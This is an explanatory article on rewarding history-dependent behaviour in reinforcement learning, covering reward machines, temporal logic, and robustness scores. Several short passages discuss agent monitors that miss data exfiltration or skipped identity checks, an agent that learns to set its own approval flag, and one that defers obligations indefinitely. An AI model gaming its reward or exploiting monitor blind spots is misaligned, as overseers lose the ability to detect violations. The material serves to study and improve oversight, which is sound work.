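# Rewarding properties of whole trajectories when evaluators only see snapshots

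## Why a score for each moment can miss what happens over time

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, starts in some situation (a state), takes an action, arrives in a new state and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to increase its total reward. Engineers have trained robots and game-playing programs this way, and now also train language models that write code and operate other software.

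Rewards are usually assigned to single moments. A robot gets a point in the frame where the cup stands on the table, and a software agent loses one at the step where it runs a forbidden command. The evaluator sees only a snapshot: one state, one video frame, one message, or one tool call (an instruction that an agent sends to another program). But much of what people want from an agent depends on more than one moment, such as asking before deleting something or doing on Friday what it promised on Monday. These are features of the trajectory, or run, which is the whole sequence of states and actions. A prefix is the part of a run that has happened so far.

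The standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function. The agent tries to maximise its expected return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state. A history-dependent, or non-Markovian, reward can depend on anything that happened earlier. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) defines a non-Markovian reward as a function from state histories to rewards.

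Researchers have good reasons to prefer Markov rewards. Most algorithms compute the value of a state from its own reward plus the discounted value of what comes next, and that calculation fails if the reward for a state depends on how the agent got there. The number of possible histories also grows quickly with their length. With ten possible frames, there are 10²⁰ different runs of twenty frames. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give this growth as one reason for studying Markov rewards first. They examined the "reward hypothesis", the idea that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. If the reward has to be Markov, the hypothesis is false, as a very small example shows.

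### A deletion worth both more and less than zero

Suppose an agent looks after a company's files. At the first step it can either get approval to delete a file or sit idle. At the second it can either delete the file or sit idle. A frame that shows the approval scores *a*, a frame that shows the deletion scores *d*, and an idle frame scores 0. The score of a run is the sum of its frames' scores.

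| First step | Second step | Score of the run |
|---|---|---|
| approve | delete | *a* + *d* |
| approve | idle | *a* |
| idle | delete | *d* |
| idle | idle | 0 |

The company wants the file deleted once somebody has approved, so the first run should score higher than the second. That requires *a* + *d* > *a*, or *d* > 0. The company also wants deletion without approval to score below doing nothing, which requires *d* < 0, so no value of *d* works. A bigger bonus for the approval doesn't help, because *a* appears on both sides of the first comparison and cancels. Discounting doesn't help either, because it multiplies *d* by a positive number (γᵏ if the deletion comes k steps into the run), which leaves its sign unchanged.

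In the table, the scores of the first and last runs add up to *a* + *d*, and so do the scores of the two middle runs. No choice of frame scores can therefore give the first and last runs a higher combined total than the middle two, because a sum of separate scores has no term for the combination of two events.

Abel and colleagues proved their general theorem with an example in which an agent passes through two states, with two actions available in each, and the good runs are those that use each action exactly once. Relabeling the actions in one state turns this into the approval problem. They showed that a score for each moment still can't capture the task if you change the discount or how actions lead from state to state. They also give the more everyday example of a robot on a grid that should keep moving in one direction, no matter which, when the state records only its position.

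Abel and colleagues defined a task as a set of acceptable policies and drew 200 random tasks at each of many settings, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no Markov reward that captured them, and the share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies grew less alike. Random tasks in such small environments are weak evidence about the tasks people actually set, but they show that the approval example is not an isolated case. Any particular case can be checked efficiently by writing each desired comparison as a linear inequality and using a solver to look for rewards that satisfy them all. The pair *d* > 0 and *d* < 0 is about the smallest set of inequalities with no solution.

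Adding an "approved" flag to every frame easily solves this problem. The flag lights up when approval arrives and stays lit, so each deletion frame shows whether approval came first. Scoring deletion frames +1 when the flag is lit and −1 when it isn't satisfies both of the company's wishes using only single snapshots.

The flag works because it records the relevant history in the current state. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove used the same idea in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), adding memory to the state so that a robot could be rewarded for delivering coffee only after somebody had requested it. A later method uses a reward machine, a finite-state machine that reads labelled events and gives rewards according to its current state. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) says the machine keeps just enough memory to make a history-dependent reward Markov again, and *Reward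 Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that the whole environment becomes Markovian once the agent can observe the machine's state perfectly. These results are consistent with the theorem because Abel and colleagues take the states as given. Whether a reward is Markov depends on what the designer puts into the state as much as on the task.

The flag has to be perfectly accurate, though. A flag that turns on by mistake rewards unapproved deletions, and a flag that the agent can turn on itself is worse, because training will teach the agent to do that.

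### Missing memory and missing information

An evaluator that can't tell an approved deletion from an unapproved one may have received the approval but kept no record of it, or may never have received it because, for example, a manager gave it over the phone. We can distinguish these cases by asking whether a program with unlimited memory could tell if the deletion was approved, given everything the evaluator ever received. If it could, the evaluator lacked memory. Otherwise, more memory won't help, and someone has to give the evaluator more information.

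In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) studied the first defect using language-model agents. In their typical case, an agent reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it outside the company, and each step is harmless on its own. They recorded 357 runs of an agent on 40 simulated office tasks and tested several monitors on 72 of those runs. A language model that judged each step with no memory of earlier ones caught 52.6% of the violating runs and raised false alarms on 38.2% of the safe ones. When given the three most recent actions, it caught 57.9%, but false alarms rose to 47.1%. Another monitor kept track of the most sensitive data touched and the most powerful tool used so far, and whether the actions were reversible. It caught 94.7% of the violating runs and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the safe ones.

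The experiment is poor evidence for how much memory helps, because the winning monitor also knew which of four categories each task belonged to, and nearly all the violations fall in two of them. Data handling and communication tasks account for 180 of the 186 violating traces and only 20 of the 171 clean ones. A rule that flagged every task in those two categories, without reading any steps, would catch 97% of violations with 12% false alarms, which is about what the monitor achieved. Dhodapkar and Pishori also labelled the traces mostly with the same kind of tool-level rules that feed their monitor, and those rules can't detect whether the agent removed the private details before sending the email. But the argument for memory doesn't need an experiment. Reading credentials and sending an email are each fine alone, and a judge that sees only the email can't tell which files the agent read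 before sending it.

The second defect is easy to create deliberately. *trajectory-judge* (2026) uses two language models to judge whether a customer-support agent's run went wrong. The first judge sees every thought, tool call and result. The second sees only the goal and the final answer, and may report a fault only if the answer itself gives a reason to. If the agent skips an identity check and then writes a flawless reply, the second judge can't report the skipped check, however good its memory, because nothing in the reply reveals it.

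Fixing both defects may still not be enough. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a language-model judge received the full transcript of each run, including every tool call, and the official grader's source code. It missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the grader had found by mechanically matching tool-call parameters against a rule. When the judge also received the server's audit logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two new false alarms. The sample is small, with 27 violations and one judge model, but the judge didn't apply the rule reliably even though it had been given both the rule and the relevant facts.

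### Writing rules about time

Three kinds of rule come up often. Consistency requires an agent's later actions and statements to fit its earlier ones. For example, an agent that has told a customer a ticket is non-refundable should not later call it refundable. Causal order requires one event to happen only after another that permits it, such as deleting something only after approval. A kept commitment requires a promise or obligation to lead eventually to the act it calls for. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives the example of a company that must eventually pay a valid invoice it receives, whether at once or months later.

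A machine can check such rules only if somebody writes them down exactly. The usual language is linear temporal logic (LTL), which computer scientists developed for reasoning about programs. Pnueli (1977) gave an early statement of its central idea, that whenever one situation arises, another is sure to follow eventually. LTL takes basic facts that are true or false at each step, joins them with the ordinary connectives ¬ ("not"), ∨ ("or") and → ("implies"), and adds operators for time:

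- □p, "always p": p holds now and at every later step.
- ◇p, "eventually p": p holds now or at some later step.
- p U q, "p until q": q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.

"Until" in this sense guarantees that q eventually holds. That is often too strong, so there is also a weak until, p W q, which is also true if p holds forever and q never does. In symbols, p W q is □p ∨ (p U q).

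A labeller (in the literature, a labelling function) is the program, model or person that determines which basic facts hold at each step. It takes the run so far and returns the set of facts that are true now. The latest step is enough for simple facts, such as whether a light is red or a car has stopped. With language it often isn't, and Alamdari and colleagues point out that a single output may reveal only some of the relevant facts. For example, a labeller can recognise "Yes, go ahead" as an approval only if it has access to the question that came before. The labeller also limits what rules can cover, because a formula can't refer to approval if the labeller has no label for it, and the problem of missing information then returns.

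The three examples now fit on a line each. All three follow templates in Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, an online catalogue of common rules:

- Consistency: □(said_nonrefundable → □¬said_refundable)
- Causal order: ¬delete W approve
- Commitment kept: □(invoice → ◇pay)

These formulas are slightly looser than they look. The second uses the weak until because an agent that neither sought approval nor deleted anything would violate the strong version. The second formula also lets one approval cover any number of later deletions. If every deletion needs a fresh approval, the rule needs a second clause, □(delete → ○(¬delete W approve)), where ○ means "at the next step". Specification Patterns' *Response Property Pattern* likewise notes that several causes can share one effect, so two invoices followed by one payment satisfy the third formula. Invoices need separate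 labels if each must have its own payment.

Causal order, which requires every effect to have a cause before it, is also easy to confuse with keeping commitments, which requires every cause to have an effect after it. An agent can satisfy either one and break the other. The company with the files wanted both causal order (¬delete W approve) and kept commitments (□(approve → ◇delete)). In the two-step example, only approve-then-delete and idle-then-idle satisfy both, and no sum of frame scores could rank both of those runs above the other two.

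### When a violation shows

A monitor is a program that reads a run step by step, stores what it needs to check a rule, and reports whether the rule is met, broken or undecided. Its reports are much more useful for some kinds of rule than for others.

A safety property is a rule that something bad never happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985) made this precise in *Defining Liveness*. If a run breaks the rule, it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo the violation. The consistency and causal-order formulas are both safety properties. The monitor can report an unapproved deletion as soon as it occurs, so a trainer knows which step to penalise.

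The invoice rule is a response property: whenever one event occurs, another must follow. It belongs to the class that Alpern and Schneider call liveness, where every prefix, however bad it looks, still has some continuation that satisfies the rule. An invoice unpaid after a year may yet be paid tomorrow. Nor can the monitor ever declare the rule met, since a new invoice may arrive the day after. On a run that might continue, the verdict stays at undecided for good. (Some methods replace the verdict with a number, robustness, for how nearly a run meets a rule.)

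A system can satisfy every safety property by doing nothing useful, a problem Manna and Pnueli (1990) describe in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*. Take the rule that two processes must never use a shared resource at the same time. A system that never lets either process use the resource obeys this rule. Similarly, an agent that never deletes anything always satisfies ¬delete W approve. To require the agent to do some work, the specification also needs a response property.

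The practical remedy is a deadline. "Pay within 30 days" is a safety property because any violation can be observed on day 31. Declaring the run over has a similar effect, because any payment still due then counts as missed. Without a deadline or a declared end, an agent that loses points only for proven violations can put off every payment forever without penalty.

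## The coffee robot: rewarding a delivery only if it was requested

The "approved" flag that solved the file-deletion problem was easy to think of. But Bacchus and colleagues wrote that working out what to add to the state generally "requires considerable cleverness", especially if the enlarged problem has to stay small enough to solve. In 1996 they introduced an algorithm that takes the designer's description of which behaviour to reward and works out what the state must record.

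In their coffee example, a robot rewarded for every delivery would do best by delivering coffee all day, whether or not anyone wanted it. Only a delivery that follows a request should earn a reward but, as with the deletions, the current state alone doesn't show whether there was a request.

Bacchus and colleagues were working on planning, where a program is given all the transition probabilities in advance and computes the best policy instead of learning it by trial and error. They kept the states, actions and probabilities of a Markov decision process and changed only the reward function, which takes the whole history s₀, s₁, …, sₙ as its input. The literature calls the result a decision process with non-Markovian rewards. There are infinitely many histories, so the designer can't list a reward for each one and instead writes a few formulas and attaches a number to each. At every step,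 the robot receives the sum of the numbers whose formulas are true of the history so far.

### Formulas about the past

A forward-looking rule such as □(request → ◇deliver) is awkward to pay rewards on, because its verdict can stay undecided forever. Bacchus and colleagues therefore used a version of LTL whose operators look backwards:

- ⊖p, "previously p": p held one step ago.
- p S q, "p since q": q held at some step so far, possibly the current one, and p has held at every step after that.
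- once p: p held at some step so far, possibly the current one.

Every formula built from these operators is either true or false at every step, so the program can give the reward immediately. It also never has to determine that the robot has neglected a request, because a robot that ignores one gets no reward for it, and discounting makes a late reward worth less than a prompt one.

"Pay for coffee that somebody requested" turns out to have several meanings, which the logic keeps apart (∧ is "and"):

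- Eventual response: deliver ∧ once request
- Bounded response: deliver ∧ ⊖ₖ request, where ⊖ₖ means "at one of the last k steps"
- First-only response: deliver ∧ ⊖(¬deliver S request)

The eventual version rewards every delivery after the first request, so a single order on Monday morning lets the robot earn rewards for coffee all week. The bounded version stops this after k steps but still rewards several deliveries within them. In the first-only version, the part in brackets means that a request is outstanding, because nothing has been delivered since the last one. The whole formula is true when a delivery happens now and a request was outstanding one step ago. A designer who wants both a deadline and a single reward can join the last two formulas with "and".

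The rewards from different formulas add up, so several formulas together can also reward speed. Suppose a delivery earns 1 if the request came one step ago, another 1 if it came within the last two steps, and another 1 if it came within the last three. Then delivering after one step earns 3, after two steps 2, and after three steps 1.

### A machine with two states

The first-only formula needs only one bit of memory, to record whether a request is outstanding. The following reward machine stores that bit as its state, *idle* or *waiting*, and gives a reward of 1 for the first delivery after each request.

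| Current state | What happens at this step | Payment | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle | nothing | 0 | idle |
| idle | delivery only | 0 | idle |
| idle | request, with or without a delivery | 0 | waiting |
| waiting | no delivery, with or without another request | 0 | waiting |
| waiting | delivery only | 1 | idle |
| waiting | delivery and a new request | 1 | waiting |

Here is the machine on a run of eight steps, starting in *idle*:

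| Step | Event | State before | Payment | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | delivery | idle | 0 | idle |
| 2 | request | idle | 0 | waiting |
| 3 | nothing | waiting | 0 | waiting |
| 4 | delivery | waiting | 1 | idle |
| 5 | delivery | idle | 0 | idle |
| 6 | request | idle | 0 | waiting |
| 7 | request | waiting | 0 | waiting |
| 8 | delivery | waiting | 1 | idle |

The robot receives a total reward of 2. A reward for every delivery would have given 4. The eventual-response formula would have given 3, because it also rewards the second cup at step 5. The bounded formula with k = 3 would also have given 3.

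Steps 6 to 8 may look unfair if two people asked for coffee, because the robot earns 1 for the first cup and the machine then returns to *idle*, so a second cup would earn nothing. One bit can't record how many requests are outstanding. A machine with N + 1 states can keep track of up to N requests, but no finite machine can track a queue of unlimited length.

### Regression

I found the bit above by looking at the formula, but Bacchus and colleagues' algorithm finds it mechanically, by regression. The regression of a formula through the current state is the condition that must have held one step ago for the formula to be true now.

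The program replaces each basic fact with "true" or "false" by checking the current state, and replaces ⊖p with p. For "since", it uses the fact that p S q holds now if q holds now, or if p holds now and p S q held one step ago.

Take the first-only formula, deliver ∧ ⊖(¬deliver S request). If the current state contains no delivery, the formula is false whatever happened earlier. If it does contain one, the formula regresses to ¬deliver S request, so a request must have been outstanding one step ago. The program then regresses that condition through the earlier state, with three possible results:

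- If a request arrived at that step, the condition is true, and nothing earlier matters.
- If a delivery happened without a new request, the condition is false.
- If neither happened, the result is ¬deliver S request again, now about the step before.

Regression gives the same formula again, so the program never needs to store anything else about the past. The three results also match how the machine in the table moves between *idle* and *waiting*.

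The algorithm uses regression to build an ordinary Markov decision process. Each state in the new problem pairs an original state with a formula that is true of the history leading to it. The algorithm first collects, for each original state, the formulas that might matter to a later reward. It then starts with a one-step history, determines which of those formulas are true, and attaches them to the state as a label. For each possible next state, it uses regression to determine the new label and copies the transition probability from the original problem. It continues until no new pairs appear. Each pair contains enough information to determine whether each reward formula is true, so the reward depends only on the current pair.

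Bacchus and colleagues proved that this construction always works for rewards written in their logic. Any policy for the new problem corresponds to a policy for the original with the same expected return, so solving the new problem with an ordinary planning method also solves the original. While working, the robot observes only the original states and updates the label itself.

### How much memory a rule needs

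For the coffee robot, the construction at most doubles the number of states, but other formulas add more. Bacchus and colleagues give an example with two basic facts, P and Q, and so four original states. The reward is given when Q holds now and P held two steps ago. Where Q is false, the label only has to record whether P held one step ago, which gives two versions of each state. Where Q is true, the label must also record whether P held two steps ago, which gives four versions of each state and brings the total to twelve.

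In the worst case, each original state needs up to 2ᴸ labels, where L is the total length of the reward formulas. Some short rules do need exponential memory. To reward a delivery exactly n steps after a request, the program must record which of the last n steps had a request. There are 2ⁿ possibilities, which is over a million when n = 20. Rewarding a delivery *within* n steps of a request takes much less memory, because the program only has to track the time since the latest request. This takes n + 1 values, or 21 when n = 20. A designer who can accept "within" instead of "exactly" should usually do so.

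Finding the smallest set of labels can itself take exponential time. *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1997) avoids listing the enlarged states. It adds variables such as "a request is outstanding" to a compact description of the problem and uses a planner that can ignore variables when they make no difference. If bad weather makes every delivery too risky, for example, the planner can stop distinguishing recent orders from old ones. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) instead uses a forward-looking formula and rewrites it after each step into what must still happen. This lets a planner build only the parts of the enlarged problem that its search reaches. The rewriting operation, called progression, can also be used to check the logs of software agents.

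### Learning with a reward machine

An agent that learns by trial and error doesn't know the transition probabilities, so it can't plan this way. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) showed how such an agent can use the machine to learn faster. The designer can write the machine directly or translate it from a logical formula. In the general version, the machine's reward can also depend on the environment's state and the agent's action, so a robot can lose a little reward for using too much force.

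The simplest approach is to show the agent the machine's state. A standard algorithm, Q-learning, estimates the return from taking action a in state s. With a machine in state u, it estimates q(s, u, a) instead, and after each step moves that estimate towards

r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′),

where r is the reward, s′ and u′ are the next states, and the maximum is over the next action a′. The reward is Markov in the pair (s, u), so the usual guarantees apply. But this approach makes no use of the fact that the agent could read the whole machine and not just its current state. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe three ways to do that.

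**Counterfactual updates** use one step to update the algorithm's estimates for every state the machine could have been in. In the eight-step run above, the robot's first delivery earned nothing because the machine was idle, but the table shows that the same delivery would have earned 1 if the machine had been waiting. The algorithm updates its estimates for both cases, so the robot learns how to deliver coffee even before anyone has asked for it. This is valid because the machine's state affects only the reward, not the probabilities that govern the robot's movement through the building. With tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate estimate for every combination, the method still converges to an optimal policy.

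**Task decomposition** trains a separate small policy for each move between machine states, such as "get the coffee" and "reach the office", and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. It often learns quickly at first but can settle on a worse solution, because each small policy finishes its own part as fast as possible. For example, a robot may go to the nearest coffee machine even when one slightly farther away is on the way to the office.

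**Reward shaping** adds small rewards along the way. The algorithm treats the reward machine as a small planning problem and calculates how much each of its states could be worth. In one task, the robot must deliver coffee without stepping on any decorations, and earns 1 at the end if it succeeds. With a discount of 0.9, shaping adds 0.09 for each step the robot spends without coffee and 0.1 for each step with it. Oddly, it also adds 0.9 or 1 for breaking a decoration, which ends the run. The optimal policy doesn't change, because the added rewards have the same discounted total, 0.9, however the run goes. They can still affect how fast the agent learns. In the experiments, shaping helped ordinary Q-learning and counterfactual updates in grid worlds but didn't help in environments with continuous states.

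The clearest test of these methods used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. The robot had to run back and forth between two points as many times as possible in 1,000 steps, earning 1,000 for each lap minus a small penalty for force. By the end of learning, agents trained with counterfactual updates completed about 9 laps, averaged over 20 training runs, and those trained with task decomposition completed about 6. The task decomposition agents ran at full speed into each turning point and overshot it, while the counterfactual agents learned to slow down first. An agent that saw the reward machine's state but used neither method was still no better than random after 30 million steps. Task decomposition did better on a second task, in which the robot had to run through a chain of intermediate points to a distant one. Agents trained with it finished in under 90 steps, while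 those trained with counterfactual updates took 120 steps in some runs and were unreliable.

The agent that failed had all the memory it needed. Making a reward Markov ensures that the right behaviour scores highest, but a learner may never find that behaviour if rewards are too rare.

Later methods need less experience, at least in small environments. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) describes an algorithm that receives the reward machine in advance and learns the transition probabilities. On the four largest benchmarks, it converged after 3,800 to 5,800 interactions. The original Q-learning algorithm for reward machines, which uses the same kind of counterfactual updates, needed 500,000 to 10 million.

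### What a finite machine can't express

A reward machine can distinguish any histories that can be told apart by regular expressions, the patterns used in text search. This is slightly more than the 1996 logic can do. Thiébaux and colleagues point out that the logic can't express conditions such as "an even number of steps", so it can't reward every second delivery, while a machine with two states can. Neither the logic nor a reward machine can compare counts that grow without limit, such as steps to the left and to the right, or requests and deliveries when the queue has no maximum length, because that requires a counter with unlimited memory.

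*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that LTL can express rules about infinite sequences that reward machines can't. Suppose the robot's policy breaks a decoration with probability ε at every step. Unless ε is zero, the robot will almost surely break one eventually. The LTL rule □¬break, which means "never break a decoration", ranks the policy with ε = 0 above all the others and treats the others as equally bad.

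No reward machine can reproduce that ranking. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a tiny change in a policy can only make a tiny change in its expected return from a reward machine. If all the careless policies scored the same, the careful one would have to score the same too. For training, though, the reward machine's behaviour is usually preferable. A robot that used to break something every ten steps and now does so every thousand has improved, and its reward should reflect that. Plain LTL has the opposite weakness, since each run simply passes or fails. It can't rank three policies as good, better and best if each always produces the same run. (Monitors that report robustness avoid this.)

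### Limits that memory removes

Abel and colleagues studied three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of runs, like the one in the file-deletion table. For each, they proved that there is a task in some environment that no Markov reward can express.

For example, their grid robot must keep to one direction. Suppose all four constant policies earn the highest possible return, and the robot occasionally slips, so it could end up in any cell. A policy earns the maximum only if it chooses a best action in every cell it might reach, so "right" and "up" must both be best actions everywhere. A robot that goes right in some cells and up in others then also takes a best action everywhere, so it earns the maximum too, although the task forbids changing direction.

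Adding memory to the state solves this problem, as it did for the approval problem and the coffee robot. If the state also records the robot's last direction, the designer can subtract 1 from the reward for every change of direction.

More memory also makes some attitudes to risk expressible, though some require an infinite amount. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider someone who prefers a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. They proved that, with a discount of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can turn the original return into one of the usual risk-averse utilities across all conceivable runs, because whether a gamble is worthwhile can depend on how much reward the agent has already accumulated. If the state includes the running total, the designer can set the reward at each step to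 the increase in the total's square root, adjusted for the discount. The certain option is then worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. However, a running total can take infinitely many values, so a finite machine can generally only approximate it.

### Limits that memory leaves in place

In another of Abel and colleagues' examples, an acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state that the agent never reaches. Both policies produce the same runs, so no record of them can distinguish the two policies. For instance, no reward can teach the coffee robot to leave the building during a fire alarm if the alarm never sounds. Somebody has to test the alarm, which changes the environment so that the robot can reach that state.

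Memory doesn't help with goals about probabilities either. Suppose an office manager wants the robot to succeed on at least half of its runs and doesn't care whether it does better. A reward that favours successful runs makes a success rate of 90% better than one of 50%, while a reward that doesn't favour them gives the robot no reason to reach 50%. Subramani and colleagues proved that this holds even for a reward that can depend on the entire run, because the manager's goal is about how often the robot succeeds across many runs, which can't be determined from a single run.

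Skalse and Abate's most unusual examples are modal tasks, which depend on what an agent could do as well as on what it does. One is "you should always be *able* to return to the start state", which doesn't require the robot to return. Two buildings could be identical except for a storeroom door that locks behind the robot in one and stays unlocked in the other. If the robot enters the storeroom and stays there, the two runs are the same at every step, but only the run with the locked door breaks the rule. A complete recording of a run therefore wouldn't show whether the robot had broken the rule, and LTL can't express the rule because its formulas refer only to what happens along a run.

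Unlike Abel and colleagues' theorem, this result is about using one reward across different buildings. In any single building whose doors the designer understands, an ordinary Markov reward is enough, because the designer can list the places from which the robot can't get back and penalise entering them. Skalse and Abate proved that no single ordinary reward ranks policies correctly in *every* building, unless the task doesn't really depend on how the building works. The designer doesn't know the transitions, and memory helps only if earlier runs have revealed them, for example because the robot has tried the door before.

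Skalse and Abate argue that making such a list for each environment defeats much of the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is meant to work in environments that nobody has fully mapped. They also argue that modal rules can help protect a robot that trains in a simulator and later works in a real building that differs slightly from the simulation. If the robot has learned only to stay out of dangerous places, a small error could put it in one. A robot that avoids places from which danger is easy to reach has some margin for error.

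## The toast-placing robot: measuring how nearly a rule over time was met

A pass-or-fail score gives a learner little information about how to improve. Suppose a robot must put a slice of bread into a toaster, keeping its gripper closed until it reaches the slot. Its early attempts will all fail. If every failure scores 0, an attempt that ended a centimetre from the slot gets the same score as one that dropped the bread on the floor, so the robot can't learn from the scores that the first attempt was better.

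Robustness replaces the verdict with a number that is positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if the run breaks it. The size of the number shows by how much. A program can calculate robustness for any temporal-logic formula whose basic facts come from measurements.

### From a single margin to a score for the run

The calculation starts with a predicate, a basic fact of the form "this measurement is below that limit". Its margin is the limit minus the measurement. If the slot counts as reached when the gripper is less than 3 cm away, a gripper 10 cm away has a margin of −7 and one 1 cm away has a margin of 2. The logical operators then combine margins:

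| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| ¬p | the robustness of p with its sign reversed |
| p ∧ q ("and") | the smaller of the two values |
| p ∨ q ("or") | the larger of the two values |
| □p ("always") | the smallest value of p at any step |
| ◇p ("eventually") | the largest value of p at any step |

"And" takes the minimum because a combination fails as soon as one part fails. "Always" is a long "and" over all the steps, and "eventually" is a long "or". "Until" nests one inside the other. For each step t, the program takes q's value at t and p's values at all earlier steps, and keeps the smallest of these. It then chooses the t that gives the best result:

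robustness of p U q = max over t of min( q at t, smallest p before t ).

Here is a run of four steps, with all measurements in centimetres. The gripper counts as closed when its opening is below 2 cm, and the arm is clear of the toaster when its clearance is above 0.

| Step | Distance to slot | Margin of *slot* | Clearance = margin of *clear* | Gripper opening | Margin of *closed* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
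| 1 | 10 | −7 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | −3 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | −2 |

In the rule □clear ∧ (closed U slot), the first part has a robustness of 2, the smallest clearance. For the second part, the four possible values of t give −7, −3, 1 and 1, so its robustness is the largest of these, 1. The whole rule gets the smaller of 2 and 1, so the robot satisfied it with 1 cm to spare. The open gripper at step 4 does not lower the score, because the robot had already reached the slot. If the gripper had opened to 3 cm at step 2, its margin at that step would have been −1, the four values would have been −7, −3, −1 and −1, and the rule would have failed by 1 cm.

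*Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) gives this number a physical meaning. The true robustness of a run is how far the measurements could shift before the verdict changed. The number from the minimum and maximum rules can understate that distance but never overstates it. For example, "The temperature is below 20 degrees or at least 20 degrees" is true at any temperature, but at 21 degrees the rules give it a robustness of only 1.

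An average of frame scores can hide a violation that the minimum would show. Suppose the clearances had been 8, 5, −1 and 4 cm, so that the arm was 1 cm inside the toaster's outline at step 3. The minimum is −1, but the average is 4, which looks comfortable, and adding more harmless steps could raise it further. An average also stays the same if you shuffle the frames, so it can't distinguish a robot that opens its gripper after reaching the slot from one that makes the same movements in the wrong order.

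### Teaching a robot to place toast

Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, used robustness as the reward for a Baxter, a two-armed robot. They wrote their own version of temporal logic because the operators in signal temporal logic (STL), which engineers use to monitor physical systems, need time limits. A designer who wanted a robot to put a beer in the fridge would have to guess how long it should take to open the door, and a bad guess could make the task impossible. The new language works on finite runs of any length and makes time limits optional.

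The toast rule has four parts:

□¬(table ∨ toaster) ∧ ◇slot ∧ (closed U slot) ∧ □(slot → ○□open)

In words: never hit the table or the toaster, reach the slot at some point, keep the gripper closed until then, and keep it open from the next step on. The second part is redundant, because the strong "until" in the third already guarantees that the robot reaches the slot. The table, toaster and slot are box-shaped regions, and a gripper inside a box has a margin equal to its distance from the nearest face. (The robustness function printed in the paper takes the larger of the two collision margins, so avoiding either the table or the toaster would be enough. The definition calls for the smaller, so this is probably a misprint.)

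Each attempt lasted 100 time steps, or about six seconds, and the robot made ten attempts before each of 80 updates to its policy. The learning algorithm gave each attempt a weight that grew exponentially with its reward, then moved the policy a limited distance at each update towards the attempts with the largest weights. Li and colleagues removed the toaster during training, so the arm could pass through the space where the toaster would have stood, but it lost more reward the deeper it went.

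For comparison, they designed an ordinary reward by hand. At each step it was

−c₁ × (distance to slot) + c₂ × (distance to toaster) − c₃ × (gripper error).

Until the gripper first came within 3 cm of the slot, the gripper error was the size of the gripper's opening. After that, the error was how far the gripper was from fully open. Li and colleagues tuned the three coefficients by hand and reported the best result.

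The robot trained on robustness placed the toast in all ten test trials. The robot trained on the hand-made reward failed to learn the task because it never learned when to open its gripper.

Both rewards depended on the past. The hand-made one tracked whether the gripper had ever been within 3 cm of the slot, which is one bit of history, like the coffee robot's record of an outstanding request. The rewards differed in how they combined the parts of the task. The hand-made reward adds them up, so the robot can make up for bad gripper timing by staying close to the slot, depending on the coefficients. It also rewards the robot at every moment for being far from the toaster, although the slot is in the toaster. With robustness, the toaster affects the reward only when avoiding a collision is the part of the task the robot did worst on. But Li and colleagues couldn't search thoroughly for good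 coefficients on a physical robot, so a better-tuned sum might have worked.

They could do more tuning in simulation, where they trained a three-joint arm on two tasks. In the first, the arm had to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles. In the second, it had to visit a red, a green and a blue goal in that order, without returning to any of them, while avoiding three obstacles. They compared robustness with two other rewards, one that gave fixed amounts for reaching goals and hitting obstacles, and one based on distances, whose coefficients they chose by grid search. For the second task, they supplemented these two rewards with a record of which goals the arm had visited.

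On the first task, the well-tuned distance reward did about as well as robustness. On the second, robustness did considerably better than both alternatives, and the fixed rewards never produced a useful policy. Li and colleagues scored all the policies by robustness, which favours the policy trained on it, and ran each comparison with only four random seeds. The pattern still makes sense, because a designer can balance two or three distances by hand, but the second task's formula joins many conditions about order, which a weighted sum has to trade off against each other.

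### Progress hidden behind the worst part

Because robustness takes the minimum over the parts of a task, training concentrates on whichever part is worst. Li and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it also means the reward doesn't reflect progress on the other parts. If a task has three parts, each with a margin of −1, and the robot improves two of them to −0.5, the minimum is still −1 and the reward doesn't change. A learner that explores by making small random changes will usually improve some parts and not others, and it gets no reward for those improvements.

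One repair is to replace the minimum with a smooth approximation:

min(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ −(1/β) log( e^(−βx₁) + … + e^(−βxₙ) ).

Every part now affects the result a little, and the worst part affects it most. A larger β brings the result closer to the true minimum. The maximum has a matching formula. Li, Ma and Belta (2017) used these formulas in *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, mainly because they have gradients, which show how to change each measurement to raise the score. Their algorithm nudges each sampled run in that direction, then fits the policy to the nudged runs.

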